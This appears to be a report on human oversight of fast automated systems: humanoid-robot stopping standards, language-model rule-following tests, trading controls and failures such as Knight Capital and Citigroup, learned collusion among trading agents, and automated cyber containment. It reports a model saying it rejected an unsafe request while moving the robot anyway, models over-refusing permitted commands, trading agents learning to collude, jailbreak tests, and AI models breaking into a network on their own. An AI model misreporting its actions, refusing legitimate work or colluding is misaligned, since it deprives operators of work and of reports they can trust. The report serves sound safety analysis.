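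In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines, the reasoning model tracked the workflow while the newer Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled a humanoid's arms and hands. The robot picked metal brackets from bins and placed them in the order the line needed, succeeding 96% of the time. Google did not disclose how many attempts the robot made or how long they took, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026).

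Physical Intelligence makes π0.5, the robot model in several of the tests described earlier. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, a visitor to the company reports that its robots had no force sensing and relied on cameras for everything, even inserting a key. Camera images may not show how hard the arm is pressing on someone's hand, so a separate mechanism has to limit the force.

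### Safety functions outside the model

The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which ISO revised in *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025). In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) at Siemens list four ways for people and robots to share a space under this standard and a related specification, ISO/TS 15066:

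- *Monitored stop*: the robot stands still while a person is in its area, and a safety system checks that it does.
- *Hand guiding*: a person moves the robot directly.
- *Speed and separation monitoring*: the robot slows down as a person approaches and stops before they can reach it.
- *Power and force limiting*: contact may happen, but the robot can't press or strike hard enough to exceed limits based on studies of the human body.

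Speed and separation monitoring depends on how quickly the robot stops, because a person may keep walking towards it. Another standard, ISO 13855, gives the minimum distance between a sensor that detects people and the danger behind it:

S = K × T + C

K is an assumed walking speed of 1,600 millimetres per second, and T is the time from detection until the robot stops. C allows for how far someone can reach through the sensor before it detects them. For a light curtain, a row of beams across an opening, C is 8 × (d − 14) millimetres, where d is the size of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects.

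Ding and colleagues measured these delays for a Unitree G1 humanoid in a cell of 3 by 1.5 metres. Detecting a person and sending the stop command took about 0.1 seconds. The robot needed up to another second to stop, for a total of about 1.1. With a curtain that detects objects of 30 millimetres, the distance is:

1,600 × 1.1 + 8 × (30 − 14) = 1,888 mm

That is about 1.9 metres, more than the width of the cell. A distance of 0.8 metres would be enough if the robot always stopped in 0.3 seconds, the fastest time measured.

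Even 1.9 metres may be too little. The total of 1.1 seconds appears to include only 39 milliseconds for the wireless message, the longest delay measured, but the system allows up to 192 milliseconds before it treats the connection as lost. Allowing for that full delay raises the distance to about 2.2 metres. If the robot is also walking towards the curtain at half a metre per second, it would cover at least another half metre before it stopped.

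### When cutting power makes the robot fall

The simplest protective stop cuts power to the motors. In a Siemens example that Ding and colleagues use for comparison, two monitored switches cut the power, with an estimated 1.45 dangerous failures per billion hours. Engineers can calculate this rate because the switches are simple and their failure rates are known.

A walking humanoid would fall if its power were cut. It has to stop under control and then keep balancing, so its safe state depends on working software. Ding and colleagues call this the *fail-passive gap*. They could assess the light curtain, the safety computer and the wireless link by established methods, but had no failure rate for the network that balances the robot.

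Stopping a legged robot suddenly can make it fall, and a robot with one foot in the air has to put it down before it can stand still. Engineers therefore have to base the separation distance on the slowest stop, which is one that begins mid-step.

The researchers cut the robot's connection to the safety computer in four ways, three times each. The robot came to a balanced standstill within 1.3 seconds in all 12 trials. This is encouraging, but 12 trials without a fall are compatible with a fall rate of up to 22%.

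*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) proposes a monitor, a network that predicts whether the robot can still stop safely from its current position. If the robot is about to lose that ability, the monitor can start the stop early. The switch in the Simplex architecture addresses the same problem, but this monitor learns the boundary between positions where the robot can and can't stop safely, so it doesn't provide the guarantee a certifier would want.

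A new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to cover industrial robots that must actively balance on legs or wheels. In its proposal, ISO explains that the rules for driverless trucks exclude these robots, while ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of robots moving around. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* lists the text as a committee draft. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, so publication is likely around mid-2028. A parallel European project started in January 2026, according to the German standards body DIN.

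Until then, a manufacturer can certify the equipment around a humanoid but has no dedicated standard for certifying how the robot stops. The obvious interim solution is to keep people well away with fences and light curtains, though this loses much of the benefit of a robot that can work beside people.

### Recognising a harmful instruction

A force limit won't stop a robot from gently putting bleach in a drinking glass. To refuse, the robot has to understand what the liquid is and what the glass is for. Tests of *semantic safety* measure this ability.

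Google's ASIMOV-Jailbreak contains hundreds of harmful instructions disguised as ordinary requests, set in dozens of types of scenes. 凤凰网 reports that Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of them, while the older Gemini Robotics ER 2 resisted 82%.

Neither score is for Gemini Robotics 2.5, the model that moves the arms. A reasoning model can protect the robot only from instructions that pass through it, so an attacker who could send commands straight to the action model might avoid the check. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes another Google test, ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe calls to the action model and asks a person for help when it is uncertain.

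*How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus, 2026) tests whether four small language models could follow simple rules. The models received text commands for a humanoid robot, together with invented sensor readings. They had to stop if a person was within half a metre, and stay below 30% of full speed if a person was within a metre. Other rules covered a disconnected camera, a low battery and the edge of the workspace.

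Each model received 500 commands with the full history of the session and 500 with older messages condensed into a summary.

| Model | Violations, full history | Violations, condensed history | Median response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 1 | 4.5–5.9 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 1 | 4.5–4.9 s |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19 | 36 | 3.7–4.4 s |
| Qwen3-8B | 156 | 51 | 1.3–1.8 s |

In one case, a person stood 0.6 metres from the robot and the operator asked for half speed. GPT-4o-mini wrote that it had rejected the request but moved the robot at half speed. A monitor that read only the reply would have missed the violation, but a consistency monitor that compared the reply with the command sent to the robot could have caught it.

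Models also avoided violations by refusing too much. Each session had 17 cases in which the right response was to move at 30% speed. Given the full history, Gemini moved at that speed in fewer than two of these cases on average and refused most of the rest. In simulation, a larger Qwen model had no violations, but it refused 62% of all commands.

These models are much older and smaller than the best ones now available, which may well follow the rules more reliably, but the delay is harder to fix. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers more than seven metres in 4.5 seconds, so a language model can't serve as the protective stop. Even a perfect response to the half-metre rule would often come too late, because the person could reach the robot in about 0.3 seconds and the G1 needs up to a second to stop.

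Bajrami and colleagues conclude that simple mechanisms should enforce the numerical rules and that language models should handle only decisions that can wait for a conversational reply. They also argue that a model that can't keep to a distance threshold can't be trusted with vaguer rules, such as not handing someone a knife blade-first. The second claim seems too strong, because a model that fails to check a distance sensor may still recognise a dangerous way to hold a knife, and a separate mechanism can check the distance.

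Google's documents point to a similar division of labour. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes once the area is clear. But the model card forbids customers from using ER 2 for safety-critical work, so ER 2's halt can only supplement a protective stop. In the Siemens cell, the robot also stays stopped until a person confirms that it may continue.

### What latency costs a general-purpose model

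General-purpose language models are now among the best robot controllers in tests. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks two of them above every dedicated robot model in its index, but also finds that robots are still slow.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested language models on ten household and industrial tasks with a simulated Unitree G1. Each model practiced each task five times, could keep the notes and code it wrote, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

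Astra had perfect scores for playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart brought by a conveyor. Every model also walked the robot to its goal without moving a package. But across all models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher in 90 attempts, and no model's robot got any laundry into the washing machine.

Latency is unlikely to be the main reason for these failures. Dishes and laundry stay where they are while a model computes its next action, so the difficulty was probably in grasping and placing them. A slow model mostly makes tasks like these take longer. A delay would matter far more if the robot had to react to a person stepping in front of it, but none of the ten goals required that.

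A model can also write a program that responds to sensor readings without calling the model again, so the robot can react without waiting for the model to think. An overseer can read the program before it runs, as with the web agent's program described earlier. If the model directs every movement itself, the delay returns. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 90% of attempts at a harder object-selection task on a real two-armed robot, compared with 30% for conventional control software. Using GPT-6 Astra required adjustments for latency and cost about $5 per attempt.

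Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they drive a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a trained controller. In the supervising role, the models reason in text that a monitor can read.

### European law

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, sets requirements for control systems with "self-evolving behaviour", a phrase aimed at machine learning. These systems must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. If software performs a safety function, the system must also record data on its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.

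The AI Act also requires AI systems that it classes as high-risk to log events automatically. The people overseeing these systems must be able to interrupt them with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings them to a safe state. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. The Act overlaps with the machinery rules, so a robot maker has to check which requirements apply to its product.

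Neither law requires a robot to write out its reasoning before it moves. For a fixed arm, the manufacturer can keep the learned controller out of the safety function with a separate switch that cuts the power. A humanoid's balancing network is harder to keep out, because the robot needs it to reach a safe state. The duty to record safety-related decisions could therefore extend to that network, although it isn't obvious that a network whose weights no longer change counts as self-evolving.

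Storage would not be a serious obstacle. The G1 in the Artificial Analysis test has 29 joints. Recording one four-byte command for each joint 1,000 times a second takes about 418 megabytes an hour, or 835 gigabytes for a year of 2,000 working hours. Those commands would show how the robot moved before a fall, but explaining the fall would require the fuller records needed for a replay.

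## Oversight practice in automated trading

A share often trades on several exchanges, and related funds and futures move with it. When one price changes, offers to buy or sell elsewhere are briefly out of date. Some firms race to trade on the old offers, while the firms that made them race to cancel. Ordinary market data omit failed attempts to trade or cancel, but the London Stock Exchange messages that Aquilina and colleagues studied include them.

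The average share in the FTSE 100 index had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. In half of the races, the winner beat the first loser by 46 microseconds or less. The average share's races lasted a total of 0.043 seconds a day, but races accounted for 22% of trading in the index. More than half of the races ended in less time than the fastest language-model chip described earlier would need to write one token.

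Before the market opens, a slower model can reason in writing about which shares the fast system should trade, how much it may risk and when it should stop trading. Many orders also don't depend on speed. Investors selling a large holding usually have software sell it in small pieces over several hours, which leaves time to review the plan.

An exchange can extend the deadline in a trading race, which a trading firm can't do itself. In a *batch auction*, the exchange collects orders for a short interval and fills them together at one price, so arriving a microsecond earlier brings no advantage. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that removing the races would cut the cost of trading by 17%. Taiwan's exchange once held auctions five seconds apart, which is enough time to write about 2,850 tokens at Alpamayo-R1's speed. But batching delays the effect of news on prices. Aldridge (2026) reports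 in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* that when Taiwan switched to continuous trading in 2020, smaller companies' shares became easier to trade and their prices became more accurate.

### The checks an order passes

Before an order leaves a trading firm, software compares it with a set of limits. The exchange then applies its own.

| Check | Who applies it | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
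| Price limit | Firm | An order priced too far from the current market |
| Size limit | Firm and exchange | A single order for too many shares or too much money |
| Position limit | Firm | An order that would take the firm's total holdings or debts too high |
| Message limit | Firm and exchange | A program that sends orders too fast |
| Kill switch | Firm, broker or exchange | All further orders from one program or firm |
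| Price band | Exchange | Trades too far from the recent average price |
| Trading halt | Exchange | All trading in one share, or in the whole market |

The firm's checks form a safety envelope, and most only compare an order with a stored number.

In the United States, most large companies' shares can trade only within 5% of their average price over the past five minutes. If the price stays at either limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. A 7% or 13% fall in the S&P 500 index usually halts the whole market for 15 minutes, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. These pauses give people time to find out what has happened.

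A kill switch can also cancel waiting orders, but the firm still holds the positions it has already taken and may go on losing money on them. Stopping can harm others if many firms do it at once. According to Aldridge, high-speed traders worsened the fall in American share prices during the "flash crash" of May 2010 as offers to trade disappeared, though they did not start it.

### Rules and records

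The main American rule is Rule 15c3-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out what the rule requires of brokers with direct access to an exchange. They must have controls designed to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, that have an unreasonable price or size, or that look like duplicates. The price and size limits must apply to single orders or to orders placed over a short period, because many small orders can do as much damage as one large one. Brokers must also review their controls every year, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule.

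The European Union's equivalent is Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589, known as RTS 6 (Katten, *FCA Findings Following UK Review of Algorithmic Trading Controls*). Britain kept it after leaving the EU. Firms must test each algorithm before using it, be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once, and assess their own compliance every year. They must also monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of the event.

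European firms also have to record which person or algorithm made each trading decision. The EU's 2018 clock rules let a high-frequency trader's clock differ from official time by up to 100 microseconds, while American brokers are allowed 50 milliseconds. Even the European tolerance is at least ten times the most common winning margin in a race between firms. Investigators therefore can't use two firms' clocks to work out which acted first, and need the exchange's timestamps instead.

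These records show what an algorithm did, but not why.

### Knight Capital

In 2003, the American broker Knight Capital stopped using Power Peg, a program that split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges until the original was filled. Knight left the program on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that made Power Peg stop, without testing whether the program still worked.

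In July 2012, Knight installed new software for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was about to open. The new software reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the software to seven of the eight servers but missed the eighth. No second person checked the work, and Knight had no written rule requiring a check.

The programme opened on 1 August. From about 8:01 that morning, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails reporting the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

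Then 212 customer orders switched on Power Peg, the old program on the eighth server. Without its counter, it kept sending orders after filling the originals. Senior staff noticed a large position building up, but their monitoring tool had no automatic alarms and could not block orders. While the system was still trading, engineers removed the new software from the other seven servers, which then started running Power Peg too.

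In about 45 minutes, Knight made four million trades in 154 companies' shares. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Knight first put the loss at $440 million, but the SEC later put it at over $460 million. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first case under Rule 15c3-5, according to the SEC (2013).

A position limit could have stopped the losses almost at once. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a limit of $2 million, but no software enforced it. On average, the unwanted positions grew by:

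($3.5 billion + $3.15 billion) ÷ 2,700 seconds ≈ $2.5 million per second

At that pace, an enforced limit would have blocked further orders in about a second. Knight might have needed a higher limit, because the account also held positions for other reasons, but even a $100 million limit would have stopped the program within a minute. A person would have been much slower. If an alert had arrived after five seconds, as the European rule now requires, the positions would have reached about $12 million before anyone began to read it.

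Knight had a price limit, but it didn't apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, as these 212 had. Comparing the orders leaving the system with those entering it could also have caught the fault. According to the SEC, a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the event.

Knight's software was ordinary code, but a position limit would work just as well on a learned model that kept repeating an order. The emails also show the risk of relying on readable text. They named the faulty program almost an hour and a half before the market opened, but no one was assigned to read them.

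Knight had also missed an earlier chance to improve its controls. In October 2011, it lost nearly $7.5 million after a system used test data in live trading. The company corrected that problem without asking whether other systems could send erroneous orders.

### Citigroup's basket

On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but typed the amount into the field for the number of units. The result was an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. Two British regulators investigated, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA). The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) traces how much of the order each control stopped:

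| Stage | Stopped | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks when the trader entered the order | $248 billion | $196 billion |
| Immediate blocks in the trading system | $7 billion | $189 billion |
| Automatic suspensions during trading | $163 billion | $26 billion |
| Cancellation by the trader after 14 minutes | About $25 billion | $1.4 billion already sold |

The controls and the trader stopped 99.7% of the order, but the part that sold was still 24 times what the trader had intended. A European share index fell by just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million. The algorithm was designed to spread the sale over the day, which helped limit the damage, because a faster one might have sold far more before the trader noticed.

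The order triggered 711 alerts in a single window that displayed 18 at a time. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 were hard blocks that the trader could not override. The other 646 were warnings, and the trader dismissed them all without having to scroll through them.

Citigroup's London desk had no hard limit on the value of a whole basket, although its New York desk had introduced one in 2013. London did limit each company's shares to $2 billion, but the average order in the basket was worth $1.3 billion. As at Knight, individual orders could pass the checks even though their total was far too large.

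Human monitoring failed too. The team responsible for it was on leave, and its replacement did not react to 284 alerts. Another team's software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders, and that team emailed about the other eight 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the sale. In May 2024, the two regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million.

The PRA also describes an earlier case, from 2018, in which a block contributed to a loss. A client wanted to move 3.5 million shares between accounts, which required Citigroup to buy and sell the same number at the same closing price. The exchange rejected both orders for exceeding its €20 million limit. Staff split the purchase and resent part of it, but noticed the rejected sale only after the closing auction. Citigroup had therefore bought two million shares with no price limit and no matching sale, and it lost $2.7 million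 when the price fell back the next morning. When two orders are meant to offset each other, a control that checks them separately can lead to one being executed without the other.

### Supervisors and learned models

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined how ten trading firms complied with RTS 6. All ten had adequate checks on orders before trading, and many applied these on an internal server, so an order that broke a limit could not leave the firm. Firms typically tested new algorithms with small live trades, under close monitoring, before using them fully.

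Other controls were weaker. Some firms' simulations lacked sophistication or covered too few market conditions. Some compliance staff did not understand the algorithms well enough to challenge them. Some firms that used algorithms from outside suppliers lacked a good technical understanding of how the supplier had developed them. The FCA had two of the firms formally attest to their progress, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

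The review doesn't mention AI or machine learning. Its expectations apply whatever software a firm uses, but some are harder to meet with a learned model. For example, good firms kept an inventory describing what each algorithm was intended to do. A developer can write down the aim of a learned model, but can't check the description by reading the model's weights. Firms also need to define which changes are large enough to require new approval. The definition should cover retraining, which can alter a model's behaviour without any change to the code.

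India has a separate rule for algorithms with hidden logic. *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (SEBI, 2025; reprinted in full by TaxGuru, 2025), a circular from the country's securities regulator, covers algorithms that private investors use through a broker. An algorithm is a *white box* if its logic is disclosed and replicable, and a *black box* if the user doesn't know the logic and can't replicate it.

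A provider of black-box algorithms must register as a research analyst and keep a detailed research report on each algorithm. If the logic changes, the provider must register the algorithm again and write a new report. Every algorithmic order must have an identifier, so that an exchange can use a kill switch on one algorithm without stopping the others. After several delays, the rules became binding on all brokers on 1 April 2026, according to SEBI (2025).

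This definition depends on what the user knows, so it covers both a simple rule the provider keeps secret and a neural network that even its developers can't explain. A research report could describe the simple rule completely, but for the network it could cover the training data, tests and intended use, not the reason for each trade. If each update counts as a change of logic, a model retrained every night would need a new registration every day.

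India's exchanges add limits that don't depend on understanding the algorithm. The National Stock Exchange's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2025) explains that providers' algorithms must run on the broker's servers, which leaves the broker in charge of risk controls. Algorithms also may not place market orders, which trade at whatever price is available. Citigroup's unlimited purchase in 2018 was a market order.

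### Harms that order limits miss

A trading model can do harm even when each of its orders looks normal, so firms also search their records for patterns of manipulation, such as the repeated cancellations described earlier. The FCA found that some firms had not invested enough in this surveillance, and that a few employees sometimes had to investigate a large volume of alerts. Some firms also considered misconduct more thoroughly when reviewing past trades than when testing models before release.

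Learned collusion is even harder to detect. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which several AI traders know what an asset is really worth. If the asset is underpriced, each can profit by buying, but heavy buying pushes the price up and reduces everyone's profit. Under competition, the traders buy so much that little profit remains, although they would all earn more if each bought less.

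The traders used *Q-learning*, a simple method that keeps an estimate of how well each action pays and updates it after every trade:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × latest result

The number α determines how quickly old results lose influence, and the latest result includes expected future profit. The traders could not communicate and considered only the asset's value and the previous period's value and price. They still learned, in one of two ways, to trade cautiously and earn more than they would have under competition.

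In markets with little random trading and less accurate prices, the automated traders learned to punish heavy trading. Each limited its own trading, but if the price moved far enough to suggest that a trader had traded heavily, all of them traded aggressively and profits fell. The threat of losing future profits made it worthwhile for each to keep limiting its trading.

In markets with more random trading or more accurate prices, caution came from a learning error. Suppose cautious trading always earns 5, while aggressive trading earns 20 or loses 6 with equal chance, for an average of 7. If a trader's estimate for aggressive trading is correct and the weight it gives each new result, α, is 0.3, one loss lowers the estimate to 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × (−6) = 3.1. This is below 5, so the trader switches to cautious trading and, unless it experiments again, never finds out that the estimate is too low.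 A lucky result doesn't have the same lasting effect, because the trader keeps using the strategy and later results correct the estimate.

Size limits can't detect either kind of behaviour, because the harm comes from traders placing smaller orders than they would under competition. Written reasoning might not help either, because a trader that has dropped a strategy after bad luck has no plan to collude to reveal.

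In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the finance writer Aaron Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion" because it means a secret agreement, while the researchers themselves say there was no agreement, communication or intent. His objection is strongest for the learning error, where no trader is responding to the threat of punishment. But other investors get worse prices in either case. The distinction matters more in law, where proof of an agreement may decide whether anyone is liable.

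Real trading systems may not behave this way. Dou and colleagues call their study a proof of concept, and they gave every trader the same algorithm with the same settings. Other algorithms can give different results, as studies of sellers setting product prices show. Earlier research found that Q-learning sellers typically captured about 70% of the extra profit that a monopoly would make. In the same pricing game, *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) found that two other learning methods reached competitive prices.

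More advanced algorithms can also learn to collude. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) tested a method that can set any price instead of choosing from a list. The method could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 rounds, and in 36% of simulations punishment made it unprofitable to undercut the other seller for one round. If sellers changed prices once a day, 50,000 rounds would take 137 years. At one change per second, they would take 14 hours, though a real market would be less stable than the simulation.

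High profits alone don't prove collusion, so researchers also test for punishment. They make one trained agent break the pattern, for example by trading more aggressively, and watch whether the others retaliate and then return to their old behaviour. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026) applies this approach to agents that learn to carry out large trades. A firm can't fully run this test alone because it doesn't have its rivals' models. A regulator might be able to if it could require several firms to supply their models for a shared simulation.

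Regulators could also examine one firm at a time by checking whether its algorithm regularly passed up more profitable actions. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes such an audit for sellers, and a simulation in which the audit failed to flag high prices. The auditor did not know the sellers' true costs, and the prices would have been competitive if those costs had been higher. An auditor of trading firms would probably face a similar difficulty, because a cautious order may reflect learned collusion or doubt about what the asset is worth.

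## Oversight practice in real-time cyber defence

Defenders can let software act before anyone has reviewed the action, as long as they limit it to actions they can undo. For example, a company that wrongly cuts a laptop off from its network can reconnect it a few minutes later. Automated trading is harder to reverse, because a firm's kill switch stops new trades but leaves the firm owning any shares it bought by mistake.

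### Three speeds

| Task | Time available | Written reasoning before the action |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering traffic | Microseconds to milliseconds | None |
| Isolating a machine or account | Seconds | A short text at most |
| Investigating an incident | Minutes to hours | Yes, and people have time to read it |

A filter decides whether to let each packet, a small unit of data, into the network. On a link that carries 10 gigabits per second, a packet of 1,500 bytes can arrive every 1.2 microseconds. The fastest language-model chip described earlier takes 59 microseconds to write one token, long enough for about 49 packets to arrive. Filters therefore apply fixed rules or small trained classifiers. People or slower models can reason in writing about the rules beforehand.

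Isolating a machine leaves more time for written reasoning. A model can write thousands of tokens in half a minute, but an agent also has to gather evidence and run commands, which takes longer. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports that the company's compact model took 3 to 5 minutes to complete the initial hardening of a network, while a larger cloud model took 4 to 15 minutes. These are a vendor's figures for its own product, but they suggest agents that reason as they act need minutes.

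Visible reasoning is most useful during an investigation, when an agent reads logs and emails that an attacker may have written. A monitor can step in if the agent writes that it is closing an alert because it is following an instruction in a log entry.

### How fast intruders move

An intruder usually gets into one machine and then tries to reach others. The security company CrowdStrike calls the time between these events *breakout time*. For criminal intruders in 2025, CrowdStrike (2026) reports an average breakout time of 29 minutes and a minimum of 27 seconds. It describes the average as 65% faster than in 2024, which implies a 2024 average of about 48 minutes. *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (Salivio, 2026) describes an intrusion in which data theft began within four minutes of the first access. CrowdStrike sells tools for responding quickly, and its figures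 cover only the intrusions it observed.

AI models can now also carry out a whole attack. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes tests on Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose designers reviewed its security and did not deliberately include a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in without human help in all 12 runs. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs before an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth, and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

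The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The result shows that a model can get through a hardened network on its own, but not how far it would get if software cut off the first machine that behaved strangely. In Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, the institute says that its earlier test networks also lacked active defenders, and that models were not penalised for actions that would set off alarms.

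A five-hour run is slow compared with a breakout time of 29 minutes, although the run covers the whole attack and breakout time covers only the first step. The low price may put more pressure on defenders than the speed does. Even at $200 a run, 100 simultaneous attempts would cost $20,000, and few companies have enough analysts to handle 100 incidents at once.

In September 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported record numbers of software patches but no comparable rise in attacks. By late November, however, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The NCSC added that the attacks exploited no new weaknesses.

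Attacks that run without human help are also much older than current AI. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), which argues against fighting AI with AI, gives the example of WannaCry, ransomware that spread by itself to an estimated 3 to 16 million computers in 2017. The need for fast defences therefore doesn't depend on how good AI attackers become, and companies can reduce that need by fixing the weaknesses they already know about.

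### How automated containment works

*Automated containment* cuts off a suspicious machine or account before a person has looked at the case. Microsoft's version, automatic attack disruption, is part of its Defender security software and has five main elements:

1. **A detection score.** Several specialised models and detectors examine signals from across Microsoft's security products, according to Microsoft.
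2. **A confidence threshold.** Microsoft puts its confidence for containment at 99% or higher, as quoted in trackr.live's *Defender’s Auto-Isolate Preview*.
3. **A list of permitted actions.** The examples that Microsoft gives include blocking a device's communications and suspending a compromised user account.
4. **Exempt systems.** Customers can name accounts, devices and network addresses that the software must leave alone.
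5. **A record and a way back.** The software logs each action, and staff can undo it.

The list of permitted actions works like a security playbook, one of the precommitted plans described earlier.

Exemptions from automated responses protect systems that a company can't do without, but they also give an intruder somewhere to work undisturbed. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* advises customers not to use them, because they make the product less effective against serious attacks. I still expect an exemption with close human monitoring to be the better choice for a hospital's life-support equipment.

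Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* explains that the software records containment in a table of device events that staff can search. A separate page, the Action center, lists automatic and manual actions together. Analysts can use these entries to identify what to undo, but they also need the evidence behind the score to judge whether the software was right.

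Staff decide whether to reverse a containment action. Once they have investigated, they select the action in the history and choose "Undo", according to Microsoft. A company could instead design containment to end after, say, an hour unless an analyst confirms it. This would limit the harm from a false alarm that nobody notices, but an intruder could wait for the hour to pass.

Which machine carries out the order also matters. When Defender contains a suspect device, the other computers on the network block communication with it, so containment works even if the device is switched off. Full isolation requires the device itself to respond. If it is offline, Defender keeps trying for up to three days, after which an administrator has to issue the order again, according to trackr.live.

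### Isolating now or waiting for an analyst

Whether software should isolate a machine immediately depends on how likely each error is and what it costs. Let:

- p be the chance that the alarm is real
- D be the cost of cutting off a healthy machine
- s be the chance that a real intruder reaches other machines before an analyst decides
- L be the extra damage if that happens

Then:

expected cost of isolating now = (1 − p) × D

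expected cost of waiting = p × s × L

If the alarm is real, the machine has to go offline under either policy, so both lines leave out the cost of that downtime. Isolating now is cheaper when:

p > D ÷ (D + s × L)

CrowdStrike's 29-minute average gives a rough value for s. If breakout times follow an exponential distribution, in which short times are the most common, an analyst who takes 10 minutes to decide would be too late in 29% of real attacks (1 − e^(−10/29)), and one who takes 30 minutes would be too late in 64%.

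The table uses s = 0.3 and assumes that one alarm in ten is false, so p = 0.9. The costs are invented.

| Machine | Cost of needless isolation (D) | Extra damage if the intruder spreads (L) | Isolate now | Wait 10 minutes | Isolate if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office laptop | $500 | $200,000 | $50 | $54,000 | 0.8% |
| Online shop's order server | $1 million | $2 million | $100,000 | $540,000 | 63% |
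| Airline's check-in system | $20 million | $4 million | $2 million | $1.08 million | 94% |

With these costs, software should isolate the laptop even if more than 99 alarms in 100 are false, but an analyst should examine the airline's check-in system before it is isolated. A single threshold of 99% would suit the check-in system but be far too cautious for the laptop. In practice, a company would set the laptop's threshold well above 0.8%, because employees who kept losing their connection to false alarms would soon demand exemptions.

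Reversing an isolation faster changes the decision as much as better detection does. Suppose the airline's $20 million cost comes from a two-hour outage. If staff could restore the system in 12 minutes and the cost fell in proportion, D would be $2 million and the threshold would fall from 94% to 63%. Isolating now would then be cheaper. Some systems take hours to restart however quickly someone clears the alarm, so this saving isn't available for them.

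The calculation treats every alarm as a separate event. A faulty detector could flag 10,000 laptops in the same minute and stop the whole company, which would cost far more than 10,000 times $500. An attacker could also set off false alarms on purpose so that the defences disrupt the company. A cap on how many machines the software may isolate in an hour would limit both risks, but it would leave some infected machines connected during a real mass attack.

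### The CrowdStrike update

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike caused a mass outage by sending new detection rules to Windows computers that ran its Falcon security software. One rule checked 21 pieces of information, but the program supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the missing one, it read past the end of the list and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike withdrew the rules after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that they had crashed 8.5 million computers by then. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments. Falcon starts while Windows is loading, so many machines crashed again at each restart before they could receive the correction. Staff had to go to these machines and delete the faulty file by hand.

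Although no AI model decided to shut anything down, the case is relevant here because CrowdStrike had traded review for speed. It tested new versions of the program itself in stages, and customers could choose to run an older version. Detection rules went to every customer at once because they were meant to respond quickly to new threats. An automatic check examined the rules first, but it also assumed that the program would supply 21 pieces of information. Earlier rules had accepted any value for the 21st, so testing had not exposed the mismatch.

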